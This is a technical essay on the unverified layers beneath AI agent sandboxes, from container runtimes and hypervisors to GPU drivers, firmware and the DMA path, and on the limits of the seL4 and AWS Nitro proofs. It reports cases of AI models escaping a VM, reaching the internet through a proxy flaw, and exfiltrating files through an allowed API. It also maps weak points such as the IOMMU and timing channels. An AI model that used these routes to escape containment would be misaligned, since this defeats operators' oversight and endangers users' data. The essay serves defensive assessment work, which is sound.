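# The unverified layers beneath AI sandboxes, from GPU firmware to hypervisors

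## Listing what an AI sandbox depends on

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running software that the computer's owner does not trust. Browsers use sandboxes for code from web pages, and cloud companies use them to keep customers apart on shared machines. AI developers now use them for agents, which are language models that write programs, run them and act on the results, often with nobody watching each step. The sandbox limits which files, machines and networks those programs can reach. Training a model to behave well lowers the risk but gives no firm guarantee, as Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues argue in *Airlock* (2026), so operators should treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce the limits from outside it.

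Those limits hold only while the software, firmware and hardware under the sandbox work correctly. Very little of that has been formally verified, meaning that a machine-checked proof shows it meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The small operating system kernel seL4 has such a proof, but the proof assumes correct hardware and well-behaved devices, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. An operator who builds on seL4 therefore still depends on millions of lines of unproved code once the server needs a graphics driver.

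Most sandboxes don't have a kernel that has been proved correct. They run on Linux, whose source tree held 41.6 million lines in November 2026, including 31.4 million lines of code and the rest comments and blank lines, according to a Phoronix count reported in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). That figure overstates what any one server depends on, because much of the source may be irrelevant to a given machine, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) points out. It overstates less for a server with a graphics processor, because graphics drivers can be very large. AMD's was the largest single component of Linux 7.2, at nearly 6.4 million lines, according to Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*.

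### One request through a GPU server

Suppose an agent has written a short program that multiplies two large matrices on a graphics processor (GPU) and sends the answer to another machine. The program runs in a container inside a virtual machine on a server in a data centre. Many real sandboxes leave out one or two of these layers.

| Layer | What it controls | Who can read the source |
|---|---|---|
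| Container | Which processes, files and network interfaces the program can use | Anyone, for the common Linux tools |
| Guest kernel | Everything inside the virtual machine | Anyone, if it is Linux |
| Hypervisor | The boundary between virtual machines, and their virtual devices | Anyone, for KVM, QEMU and Firecracker; mainly the vendor, for Apple's and Microsoft's |
| Host kernel | The server's memory, processors, disks and network cards | Anyone, if it is Linux |
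| GPU driver | Programs' access to the GPU | Anyone, for the kernel part of AMD's and of NVIDIA's current one; NVIDIA keeps its user-space part closed |
| Accelerator firmware | Start-up and management of the GPU | Mainly the vendor |
| Board firmware | What the server loads at power-on, and remote management | Mainly the vendor |
| Network and cluster software | Where containers run and which addresses they can reach | Mixed: Kubernetes is open, firmware in switches and network cards mostly closed |

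A container is a group of processes that share the host's operating system kernel, which isolates them from the rest of the system. The host is the physical server and the operating system beneath the sandbox. To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, and the kernel does the work in kernel mode, the processor state in which code can change any memory and command any device. Linux drivers also run in kernel mode, so a flaw in one driver can expose the whole kernel. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents, classifies sandboxes by where the boundary lies. It groups containers with other designs that share the host's kernel, separately from designs whose boundary is inside a language runtime, such as Java's. Google's gVisor reduces a container's dependence on the host kernel by handling system calls in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

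In the example, the container sits inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel, so the program's system calls go to that guest kernel. An assessor should expect a capable agent to take over the guest kernel eventually, and count only the controls outside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists six main isolation mechanisms around the VM in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent. Only two are outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent fully controlled it.

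The hypervisor runs virtual machines (VMs) and keeps them apart. On Linux it usually has two parts. KVM, inside the host kernel, uses processor features to give each VM its own memory, and a separate program such as QEMU simulates the disks and network cards that a guest needs. When the guest sends data, its driver writes the data into a buffer in shared memory, adds the buffer's address and length to a queue, and signals the device code, which typically runs on the host. The device code then reads the queue and carries out the request. It has to cope with anything a hostile guest might write to the shared memory. A microVM has very few virtual devices, so it needs less of this code. The host kernel allocates memory and processor time and operates the real devices, so whoever controls it controls every ordinary VM on the server.

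The matrix multiplication instead goes through the GPU driver, the privileged host software that lets programs use a graphics processor or other accelerator. NVIDIA's Linux driver consists of several kernel modules and user-space components. NVIDIA publishes the source code of one version of the modules, and its Blackwell and later GPUs run only on that version. When NVIDIA moved to open modules, TechSpot noted that the user-space components stayed closed.

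Some of the driver's work happens on the GPU itself, in firmware, which is software that runs on a device's own processors. Vendors usually keep firmware closed and sign it. On an NVIDIA GPU, the management firmware runs on a controller called the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the GSP takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the CPU, by default on every GPU that supports it. The firmware ships as binary files. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports one delivery of them to the Linux firmware collection. An outside reader can trace a command through the published kernel module only until it reaches the GPU.

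Board firmware starts the server and determines what it loads first. It includes the software of the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets operators restart or reinstall the machine remotely. The program's output leaves through a network card, which has its own firmware. Cluster software sets the rules for this traffic. Kubernetes, the best-known example, assigns containers to machines and can restrict which addresses the containers reach.

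### Devices that reach memory on their own

Kernel mode governs what instructions running on the CPU can access, but a GPU can also read and write main memory without going through the CPU. This is called direct memory access (DMA), and moving large matrices any other way would be slow. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page describes the framework for giving ordinary programs and VMs access to devices, and calls DMA by far the most critical aspect of keeping such an arrangement secure. A device with unrestricted access to memory could overwrite the host kernel, and the CPU's checks on programs would not prevent it.

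The IOMMU is the hardware defence that limits which memory a device may reach by DMA. The host kernel fills in a set of tables, and the IOMMU checks each address from the device against them. Many IOMMUs were first built to translate addresses for devices with a limited range. Isolation was added later, and it can still be coarser than a single device. Two functions on one card may exchange data without going through the IOMMU, and some bridges redirect traffic before it reaches the IOMMU. Linux therefore puts devices it cannot separate into an IOMMU group, and the whole group must go to one owner. Linux also has a mode with no IOMMU protection, enabled by a setting with "unsafe" in its name. An assessor who knows only that a server has an IOMMU knows little about its isolation until someone has checked the groups and the settings.

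Both become important with passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a physical device. The guest then runs the GPU's driver itself instead of relying on the host's copy, but the host depends on the IOMMU and the device's firmware to keep the guest's commands from reaching the rest of memory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) used passthrough carefully, giving 5 of its 33 target VMs a GPU and putting each GPU in its own IOMMU group. Even with an IOMMU, a GPU can still write to the memory that the host has assigned to the GPU's driver, and *GPUBreach* (2026) reports a compromise of the host with the IOMMU switched on.

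### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for an isolation claim to hold. The *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists hardware and firmware as well as software. What the TCB contains depends on the claim. For a plain container with access to a GPU, it includes the host kernel, the GPU driver and the GPU's firmware. For a VM on a server with no GPU, it leaves out the GPU driver and firmware but adds a hypervisor.

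Abdollahi and colleagues give an unusually complete list of what their own design, Airlock, depends on. Airlock runs the agent in one confidential VM, whose memory the processor protects even from the host, and runs the program that enforces the rules in another. This removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from the TCB, along with the agent's own kernel. The TCB still includes the hardware, the platform firmware and the whole of the enforcing VM: its kernel, policy engines, device code and audit service. Although the design aims for a small TCB, the enforcing VM in the prototype runs an unproved Linux kernel. The agent can reach that kernel only through a narrow interface. The host still allocates memory and schedules the processors, and it can delay or stop the work. The guarantees don't cover physical attacks or denial of service, and some covert channels, such as the timing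 of a colluding agent's actions, remain open. The prototype lost half or more of its network bandwidth, but Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks.

Research on agent security has mostly focused on the upper layers of the stack. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers into 17 categories. Six papers fall under escape and adversarial benchmarks, five under isolation architectures and one under network egress control. No category covers GPU drivers or firmware. Because the survey was limited to papers about agents, it is weak evidence of how much attention security researchers in general give those layers. It does suggest that few people have studied them from the point of view of someone running an agent.

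### Escape and egress

Containment can fail in two ways. One is an escape, in which code in a sandbox gains access to the host or to another sandbox. The other is misuse of egress, which is any network path by which data or commands can leave the sandbox. If an agent uses such a path for something the operator never intended, containment has failed even without an escape.

Escapes come from flaws or misconfigurations in the trusted computing base (TCB), and they can happen even from a virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an AI model escaped a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on a developer's computer three times.

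Egress controls can fail even when nothing breaks out of the VM. Anthropic describes a case in which an outsider showed that Claude Cowork could send a user's files to a stranger's account. The files left through Anthropic's own API, which the network rules had to permit because the product cannot work without it. The company's proxy checked only the destination; its replacement also checks that each request carries the VM's own session token. Anthropic concludes that permission to contact an address grants every function available there. Even a short allowlist may therefore permit many functions.

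OpenAI (2026) disclosed a more serious incident in July. Models in a test environment without direct internet access reached the internet through a flaw in the one network service they could use, a proxy for installing software packages. The Stack discussed this alongside a conference talk in which OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued that microVMs are clearly better than containers or gVisor for isolating agents. He may well be right, but a stronger hypervisor does not stop an agent from exploiting a service it is allowed to contact. Airlock's guarantees, despite its hardware protection, also exclude misuse of authorised remote services. A claim that a sandbox "contains" an agent therefore needs two separate arguments, one about the TCB and one about every permitted connection.

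### Running an agent's code and running the model

A sandbox that only runs an agent's code needs no accelerator, because the model runs elsewhere and exchanges messages with the sandbox over a network. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system whose agents run in gVisor containers on Kubernetes and call models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic also uses gVisor containers for the code that Claude runs in its chat product. An operator with a setup like this can use servers without GPUs, which removes the GPU driver, the accelerator firmware and passthrough from the TCB. The connection to the model must stay open, however, and the Cowork files left through a connection of this kind.

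A server that runs the model itself needs an accelerator, so it depends on the accelerator's driver and firmware. But the operator, not the model, normally chooses which programs run on that server. The model produces text or other output, which serving software passes on. An attack from inside would have to work through that software, which gives the model much less access than a command line would.

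The hardest case is an agent that does machine-learning research, because it needs to run code of its own choosing on a GPU, which exposes the driver and firmware directly to hostile input. Needing an accelerator can also limit the choice of hypervisor. The computer-worm experiment could not use a minimal VM monitor because some of its VMs needed a GPU to run a language model, others ran Windows, and it needed read-only file mounts enforced by the hypervisor. It used QEMU and KVM for every VM.

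### Ranking the evidence

For each layer, an assessor can ask what evidence there is that it works. The list below ranks the usual kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No known flaw | Nobody has published one, perhaps because nobody has looked |
| Testing | The layer works on the cases its developers thought of |
| Fuzzing | Large amounts of machine-generated input caused no fault that the tools could detect |
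| Outside audit | Independent experts examined one version for a limited time and reported what they found |
| Memory-safe language | The language rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, in the code that keeps to its rules |
| Proof | The code meets its specification on every input that the specification covers, while the assumptions hold |

The order is a rule of thumb. A memory-safe language would not have prevented the flaw in the Cowork proxy, which was in what the proxy checked, but a good auditor might have noticed it. Partial adoption of a memory-safe language also helps less than it might seem to. Support for Rust, one such language, is officially no longer experimental in Linux 7.0, as Alden reported in *The first half of the 7.0 merge window* (2026), but that doesn't change the kernel's existing C code.

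It is harder to judge how much assurance a layer's long survival under attack provides. Anthropic put most of its review effort into its own newer components, reasoning that gVisor and seccomp, a Linux filter for system calls, had already withstood well-resourced adversaries for years. The computer-worm experiment makes a similar case for KVM, which major cloud providers use to separate customers. Such a record is better evidence than the mere absence of known flaws, since capable people had every reason to look for them. But the attackers were almost all humans with limited time, and QEMU and KVM had already been in use together under such attacks for years when Trail of Bits ran its test. It is unclear how much the record shows about security against a model that can search for hours without tiring, and closed layers such as GPU firmware have less of a record.

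Attestation is signed evidence of which software and firmware a machine is running. It can confirm that a server started with the version that was audited or formally verified, but a version with a serious flaw produces an equally valid signature, so attestation does not belong on this scale. Abdollahi and colleagues add that it does not prove that the software remains uncompromised after startup.

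## What a verified kernel or hypervisor proves and assumes

Proof is the strongest evidence an assessor is likely to see, but "formally verified" on a product page can describe a whole kernel or a few functions inside one. To judge the claim, the assessor needs to know what was proved, about which code, on which hardware, and under what assumptions. The developers of two systems, seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine, have published enough to answer most of these questions. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small part of the hypervisor on some Amazon Web Services (AWS) servers.

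### From a security policy to machine code

The seL4 proof is a chain of proofs connecting five levels. The top level is a policy on which programs may read or change which data. The levels below it are, in order, a specification of what each kernel call does, a more detailed design, the C code, and the binary code that the processor runs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines what each proof in the chain establishes.

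A functional correctness proof connects the specification to the C code by showing that every behaviour the code can produce is one the specification allows. This matters for containment because a kernel call could return the right answer and also change memory that doesn't belong to the caller. Testers can check the answer, but they can't try every combination of arguments to look for such side effects. The proof covers every combination. It also rules out buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and other undefined behaviour, since the specification allows none of them.

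A kernel can be functionally correct and still insecure, because a specification can allow something unwise. The flawed Claude Cowork proxy would have passed a proof if its specification had required only a check of the destination. The seL4 developers therefore proved security properties of the specification itself, which carry down to the code:

- Integrity means that an application cannot modify data without authorisation. Whatever changes when the kernel acts for an application must be something the policy lets that application change.
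- Confidentiality means that an application cannot learn information from other applications without explicit authorisation.
- Availability means that an application cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources.

The lowest link, binary correctness, addresses the risk that the compiler translates correct C code into incorrect machine code. In the original paper on the proof, Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler was correct. On some architectures, an automatic tool now checks seL4's compiled binary against the C code, so the operator no longer has to trust the compiler or linker, provided the build uses the right settings.

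All the security theorems hold only if the operator sets the system up correctly. Integrity fails if two supposedly isolated components have write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, the groups of programs among which seL4's domain scheduler divides processor time, and not between arbitrary threads. If an operator puts an agent and the program monitoring it in the same domain, there is no proof that the agent can't learn the monitor's secrets. To make such mistakes less likely, the developers wrote capDL, a language for describing access rights, and a start-up program that provably configures the system to match the description. This too is available only for some configurations.

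### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The seL4 project publishes a list of its proof's assumptions, so assessors know where to look for trouble. Two of the assumptions are that specific pieces of code work correctly. One is about 340 lines of Arm assembly, with a similar amount on other architectures, that handles entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware. The other is about 1,200 lines of boot code that brings the kernel into its first consistent state. The developers have reviewed both thoroughly by hand, and they once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification. Unlike the Linux kernel, this code is short enough, at roughly 1,500 lines in total, that an outside auditor could realistically read all of it.

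The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, is run within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The proof assumes, rather than shows, that the assembly code correctly manages the caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recent translations of a program's addresses into physical ones. If the TLB held an outdated entry, for example, a program might keep using memory that the kernel had already given to another program.

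The assumption about virtual memory is subtler. The developers have fully verified how the kernel uses address translation to protect itself and to separate programs. But the kernel's own reads and writes also pass through address translation, so an error in the translation tables could change what its code does. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the developers justify this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel. The proof checker did not require them to find every necessary condition. They say that readers have to trust them to have found them all, and that human error is possible here.

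The proof assumes that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Any other device capable of direct memory access (DMA) must be absent or must not misbehave. Most useful servers contain such devices, because network cards, disks and GPUs all use DMA.

Timing affects only the confidentiality proof. Two programs that cannot read each other's memory may still share a cache. When one loads data, it pushes out some of the other's, and the other can notice that its next access is slow. Sison uses this example in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) to show that ordinary memory protection does not stop programs from learning about each other. The seL4 proof covers information passed through storage inside the kernel, but not through timing. This gap matters if an agent tries to signal to an accomplice elsewhere on the machine, but it doesn't let the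 agent change anything it has no right to change.

The last two assumptions are that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, checked this proof correctly. The developers think these are far less likely to cause problems than the other assumptions. That seems right, because only a small part of Isabelle's code has to be trusted, and a separate small tool can recheck its proofs. The step from C to binary is slightly weaker because it also relies on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which give less assurance than Isabelle.

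Some practical evidence suggests that the boundary between what is proved and what is assumed is in the right place. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since the developers completed the proof in 2009. They have since found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including the boot code and hardware handling. They have also found defects in mature configurations that have no proof, such as those for several processor cores. The project is reporting on itself, and far fewer people have had a reason to attack seL4 than Linux. However, outside researchers got a similar result with CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of functional correctness. They spent about six processor-years generating test programs for it, and as of early 2011 it was the only compiler they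 had tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

The developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change. Some exercise the parts the proof assumes are correct. Others check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted, which a proof against that specification cannot establish.

### Which processors have which proofs

seL4 runs on many machines for which no proof exists. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the exact combinations of processor and settings that have one. As of May 2026 they were these:

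| Configuration and board | Can run VMs with hardware support | Completed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness, system initialisation |
| 32-bit Arm, IMX8MM-EVK | No | Functional correctness |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode, Tegra TK1 and Odroid XU4 | Yes | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm, Jetson TX2 | Yes | Functional correctness; integrity in progress |
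| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Functional correctness, without the fast path |
| Real-time variants for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V | No | Correctness of the design only; C code in progress |

The fast path is an optimised route through the kernel for its most frequent operations. The x86 proof does not cover it, so an operator who switches it on is running unproved code.

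No entry in the table combines support for virtual machines with a finished integrity or confidentiality proof. The full set of proofs exists only for a 32-bit Arm board without hypervisor mode, which is very different from the machines on which AI companies run agents. For x86 servers, the proof covers the functional correctness of a kernel that can't use the processor's virtualisation features, called VT-x. The x86 version includes code for VT-x, but that code is unverified, and the developers have found defects in it.

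Server processors also have many cores, and the seL4 proofs apply to a kernel running on a single core. In 2022, the roadmap of Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, listed multicore only as a subject for investigation. A later status talk from the seL4 Foundation described plans for a verified multikernel, which avoids much of the difficulty by running a separate copy of the kernel on each core. As of May 2026, no configuration on the verified list used this design.

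None of the verified configurations covers the IOMMU, the debugging interfaces or the kernel's start-up. Researchers have designed mechanisms called time protection, with which an operating system limits timing leaks through shared hardware much as it limits access to memory. They have not finished proving that seL4 provides it. A June 2026 talk, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026), was still about removing obstacles to such a proof.

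Even the project's own announcements need checking against the list. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) reported that the RISC-V proof had reached the machine code, a first for any 64-bit architecture, but the current list gives binary correctness only for the Sabre Lite board. The discrepancy may have a harmless explanation, but an assessor should ask for the proofs that apply to the exact version and settings in use.

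### What the proof cost

The coverage is patchy mainly because proofs take so much work. The original seL4 verification took about 20 person-years, before AI systems could write proofs of this kind. The proof was about a quarter of a million lines long when the team announced it, according to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the total had passed a million lines by 2022. The verified code is about 10,000 lines, so there are on the order of a hundred lines of proof for each line of C, although the total covers several architectures and kinds of property.

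Maintaining a verified kernel takes further work, because a change to the code generally requires a change to the proof. This work can be slow, as it has been for the 64-bit Arm version of seL4. According to its 2022 roadmap, Proofcraft had funding for the first stage of that version's functional correctness proof and was still seeking it for the later stages and the security proofs. Four years later, the functional correctness proof was complete and the integrity proof was in progress. The seL4 Foundation says that verifying software still takes longer than writing it. An operator who wants a new feature soon will often have to run it without a proof.

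### Splitting a hypervisor in two

seL4's designers could keep the kernel small from the start. The hypervisors that cloud companies use are much larger, and rewriting a whole one for verification would be impractical. Researchers at Columbia University found a way round this for KVM. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, divided it into a small core and a set of services that the core does not trust. If the core controls everything that could break the isolation between VMs, then a proof about the core is enough to establish security properties of the whole hypervisor. They called their version SeKVM, and the proof covers machines with several processors. The KVM in an ordinary Linux server is not SeKVM and inherits none of its proof.

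CertiKOS, an earlier system from Yale University, showed that a proof could cover a kernel running on several cores at once. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) named seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM as inspirations when AWS announced the engine in December 2025.

AWS had a problem similar to the Columbia researchers'. Its Nitro Hypervisor had isolated customers from one another since 2017, but it also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and it had not been designed for verification. The engineers moved the isolation logic into a new component, the Isolation Engine, and removed the old hypervisor's privileges. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the result as a separation kernel, John Rushby's 1981 term for a minimal component that divides a system into isolated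 compartments. The hypervisor still decides which VMs to create, where to put them and when to run them. To access any guest's state, it must send a request to the engine, which checks the request before acting.

The engine isolates VMs mainly by controlling the second-stage translation table. A guest kernel translates its programs' addresses into what it treats as physical addresses, and the second stage translates those into real physical addresses. The table therefore determines which memory each VM can reach. Because the engine controls it, a flaw in the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor should not expose one customer's memory to another. The rest of the hypervisor still schedules VMs, so it could prevent one from running, but that is usually a tolerable failure for containment.

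The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust, which they call μRust, without some advanced features that would have made formal reasoning harder. For each function, they wrote a contract describing the state before and after it runs. One contract covers a virtual processor's request to be switched on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return a particular error code and leave everything else in the system unchanged. Without that second requirement, a function could return the right code and still damage another VM.

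To prove that a function meets its contract, the engineers work out the weakest condition under which its code is safe. For an addition, the condition is that the sum does not overflow. They then prove that any starting state the contract allows meets this condition, and that the function always finishes.

### Noninterference

A contract describes one function at a time and doesn't directly show that secrets stay secret. For that, AWS proved a property called noninterference. It starts from an observer, such as another VM, and asks which states of the machine that observer can tell apart. Write s ~ t when states s and t look the same to the observer. The theorem then requires that, for every step the system can take:

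if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t).

Amazon Science illustrates it with two small machines, each with a public register that the observer can see and a private one that the observer can't. Both public registers hold 0, but the private register holds 0 in the first machine and 1 in the second, so the machines look identical to the observer. Both then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1. Afterwards the public registers differ, so the observer can work out the private value. The program fails the test because this step turned two indistinguishable states into distinguishable ones. If no step ever does this, the observer learns nothing about the private data, however many steps it watches.

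A VM that could never send anything out would be useless, so real systems need exceptions. The AWS theorem permits specified flows of information out of a guest, and seL4's confidentiality proof permits flows that the policy authorises. An assessor should read these exceptions carefully, because if they are too broad, the theorem can guarantee almost nothing. For integrity, AWS separately proved that an operation on one VM does not affect the private state of any other VM.

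The theorem's guarantee also depends on how the model defines the observer. If the observer has no clock, the theorem holds even for a system that leaks secrets through timing. At a 2026 conference on theorem proving, Chong, Dockins and colleagues called their definition of the observer expansive, but they did not specify in the abstract whether the observer can measure time.

### How much of the Isolation Engine the proof covers

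In a December 2025 announcement, Mulligan reported around 260,000 lines of models and proofs and described the engine as behaving as specified "for all operations", such as VM creation and memory mapping. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Chong and Dockins, 2026) gives the same size and scope. The models and proofs had grown to about 330,000 lines by June 2026, when AWS made the engine generally available.

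The stated coverage of the proofs had become narrower. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, a vice president at AWS, stated that the verification covers the hypercalls for starting, running and shutting down a VM. A hypercall is a request to the hypervisor or, in this case, to the engine beneath it. Saidi also made the broader claim that the isolation properties hold across all possible system behaviours, but a later sentence limits the assurance to events that the verification covers. Chong and colleagues likewise wrote "all operations" and then listed what was actually covered: the core hypercalls for managing VMs, power management, some utility calls, and some of the handling of aborts, which are events such as a failed memory access. Verification of PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller was still to come.

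The two descriptions are consistent if "all operations" meant all the operations in the formal model at the time, but few readers of the December announcement would have understood it that way. The narrower wording is more reliable. The line count is a poor guide to coverage, partly because many of the lines are specifications, including a model of the Graviton5 processor, rather than proofs about the engine's code.

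Servers attach GPUs and network cards through PCI, the standard connection for such devices, so a VM with its own GPU would depend most on the unfinished PCI part of the proof. An operator who only needs to run an agent's code on ordinary processors is better off. The first AWS machines with the engine use the general-purpose Graviton5 processor, and customers get the engine automatically.

Saidi gives two examples of the proof's assumptions, the correctness of the Rust compiler and of the hardware, and refers readers to an AWS whitepaper for the details. Anyone relying on the proof should check there, in particular, what it assumes about devices that use DMA and whether confidentiality covers timing. AWS has other defences in both areas. Its networking and storage run on Nitro Cards, which AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes as self-contained computers, physically separate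 from the board on which customers' work runs. This keeps a lot of complicated code away from the engine, but the proof about the engine doesn't cover the cards' firmware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a policy of limiting how far customers share critical resources. This is a sensible precaution that an auditor could check, but it isn't a formal proof of confidentiality.

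Graviton5 has 192 cores, so the engine can receive many requests at once. Mulligan reports that AWS wrote the main proof in Isabelle but used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the engine's locks work. Both sets of proofs could miss an error in how the engineers connected them. seL4's verified configurations avoid this problem only because they use a single core.

AWS's proof is also less open to outside checking than seL4's. Anyone can download seL4's code and proofs and run the checker. AWS has published the general-purpose tools behind its proof and plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Running the checker should then be easy, since an ordinary laptop checked the quarter-million-line version in half an hour, according to Amazon Science. Outside reviewers will be most useful for judging whether the specification describes the right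 properties, which will take much longer.

Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Columbia Engineering (2021) made a similar claim for SeKVM, calling it the first formally verified system for cloud computing. The defensible difference is that AWS put its system into commercial service. AWS verified most of the core of one component of the hypervisor, which is still more than any operator of a standard Linux host can show.

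### Adding a GPU to a machine running seL4

Suppose that a machine runs seL4 in a configuration covered by the integrity proof and, for simplicity, that none of its devices use DMA. One component runs an agent and another keeps an audit log, which the policy gives the agent no right to change. The agent can run any instructions, but all its memory accesses go through the processor's address translation, which the kernel controls, and all its system calls go through verified code. If the other assumptions hold, the agent cannot change the log.

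Now the operator installs a GPU and lets the agent's component run its driver. The kernel is unchanged, and its proof still passes the checker. But the GPU's DMA bypasses both the kernel's code and the processor's address translation. If the GPU writes to the memory that holds the log, the log changes even though seL4 has followed its specification. The theorem no longer applies to this machine because it assumes that DMA devices are absent or well behaved.

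The operator needs separate evidence to replace that assumption. One possibility is to verify the driver, which the seL4 project says is necessary for the proof to carry over. The driver would have to run outside the agent's component, so that the agent couldn't replace it, and its developers would have to prove that it never gives the GPU an address it shouldn't use. This is feasible for a simple device but looks hopeless at present for a modern GPU. AMD's Linux driver has nearly 6.4 million lines, more than 600 times as many as the verified part of seL4. Even a perfect driver would depend on the GPU's closed firmware to carry out its commands correctly.

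The more practical possibility is to restrict the GPU with an IOMMU, so that it can reach only the memory set aside for its work. The assessor then needs evidence for several smaller claims:

- The code that fills in the IOMMU's tables is correct. None of seL4's verified configurations covers this code.
- The IOMMU blocks every access that the tables forbid, and no other route lets the GPU bypass it.
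- The protection is active before the GPU can first use DMA, which depends partly on boot code outside the proof.

Tests can help with all of these. NOVA, another small hypervisor, recently gained support for AMD's IOMMU. According to Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure*, NOVA can restrict devices' memory access page by page and optionally record the attempts that the IOMMU blocks. A tester can use this record to confirm that forbidden accesses fail, but only for the accesses they thought to try.

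Even with a working IOMMU, the GPU can still write to its own driver's memory, and *GPUBreach* showed that this weakness matters on Linux. seL4's design helps here, even where its proof does not apply. A Linux GPU driver shares the kernel's privileges, while a driver on seL4 is normally an ordinary program. An attacker who took over the seL4 driver would gain the driver's rights but not the kernel's, as long as the driver could not control the IOMMU's tables. The operator should therefore give the driver as few rights as possible and no access to the audit log.

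On some architectures, a driver, including a GPU driver, can halt the whole system by writing to a read-only hardware register, so a verified component has to check an unverified driver's register accesses. seL4's confidentiality proof was also narrower than its integrity proof from the beginning. When NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where seL4 began, presented it, the theorem required DMA to be disabled and excluded device interrupts, which a GPU normally uses to report that it has finished a job. An operator who relies on that theorem to stop an agent from learning another program's secrets would need new evidence for both DMA and interrupts, and the proof would still not cover timing.

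## Checking the container runtime, hypervisor and host kernel

Most operators run agents in Linux containers or virtual machines that nobody has formally verified. Anyone assessing such a sandbox has to rely on weaker evidence, mainly which flaws researchers have found in each layer, what an attacker needed to exploit them, and how long they went unnoticed.

### What each kind of sandbox exposes

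In a plain container, the host kernel uses namespaces to give processes their own file tree, process list and network interfaces. Control groups cap their memory and processor time, and a seccomp filter usually blocks some system calls. Every call the filter allows goes straight to the host kernel. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and a serious flaw in the code behind any one of them can be enough for a process to escape.

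gVisor answers the calls in its substitute kernel, which its developers wrote in Go, a memory-safe language. The substitute has its own networking code and handles most of what a program asks for. It still needs memory, processor time and files from the host, but it requests them through a much shorter list of system calls. An attacker would usually have to take over the substitute kernel first and then find a flaw in the host code behind that shorter list. The operator pays for this in speed, especially with programs that open many files, and some programs fail because gVisor doesn't implement every Linux feature.

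In a VM, the processor runs the guest's instructions directly until the guest does something that needs the host, such as using a virtual device. The processor then pauses the guest and passes control to KVM, which handles the event itself or hands it to a program such as QEMU. The guest can't make host system calls, but it can send hostile input to KVM, to QEMU and to whatever host code carries out their requests. QEMU exposes a lot of code to this input because its developers wanted it to run almost any operating system, so they made it able to simulate a huge range of devices, many of them obsolete.

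Firecracker, which AWS developed for services that run customers' code on demand, replaces QEMU with a small program written in Rust. The guest gets little more than a network card, a disk, a console and a channel to the host. Firecracker relies on KVM, as QEMU does, and the host kernel still carries the guest's network traffic.

| Sandbox | What handles the program's system calls | Host code that hostile input can reach |
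|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host kernel | Most of the host kernel's system calls, and the container runtime during set-up |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel running as an ordinary program | The substitute kernel, and a short list of host system calls |
| Full VM (QEMU with KVM) | The guest kernel | KVM, many virtual devices and their libraries, and the host kernel code behind them |
| MicroVM (Firecracker with KVM) | The guest kernel | KVM, a few virtual devices, and the host kernel code behind them |

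### Container runtimes

A container runtime sets up a container's restrictions and starts its first process. Docker and Kubernetes normally use a runtime called runc. It usually runs as root, the Linux account with full privileges, and during set-up it handles files and settings from the container's image. A mistake in handling them can give whoever made the image access to the host.

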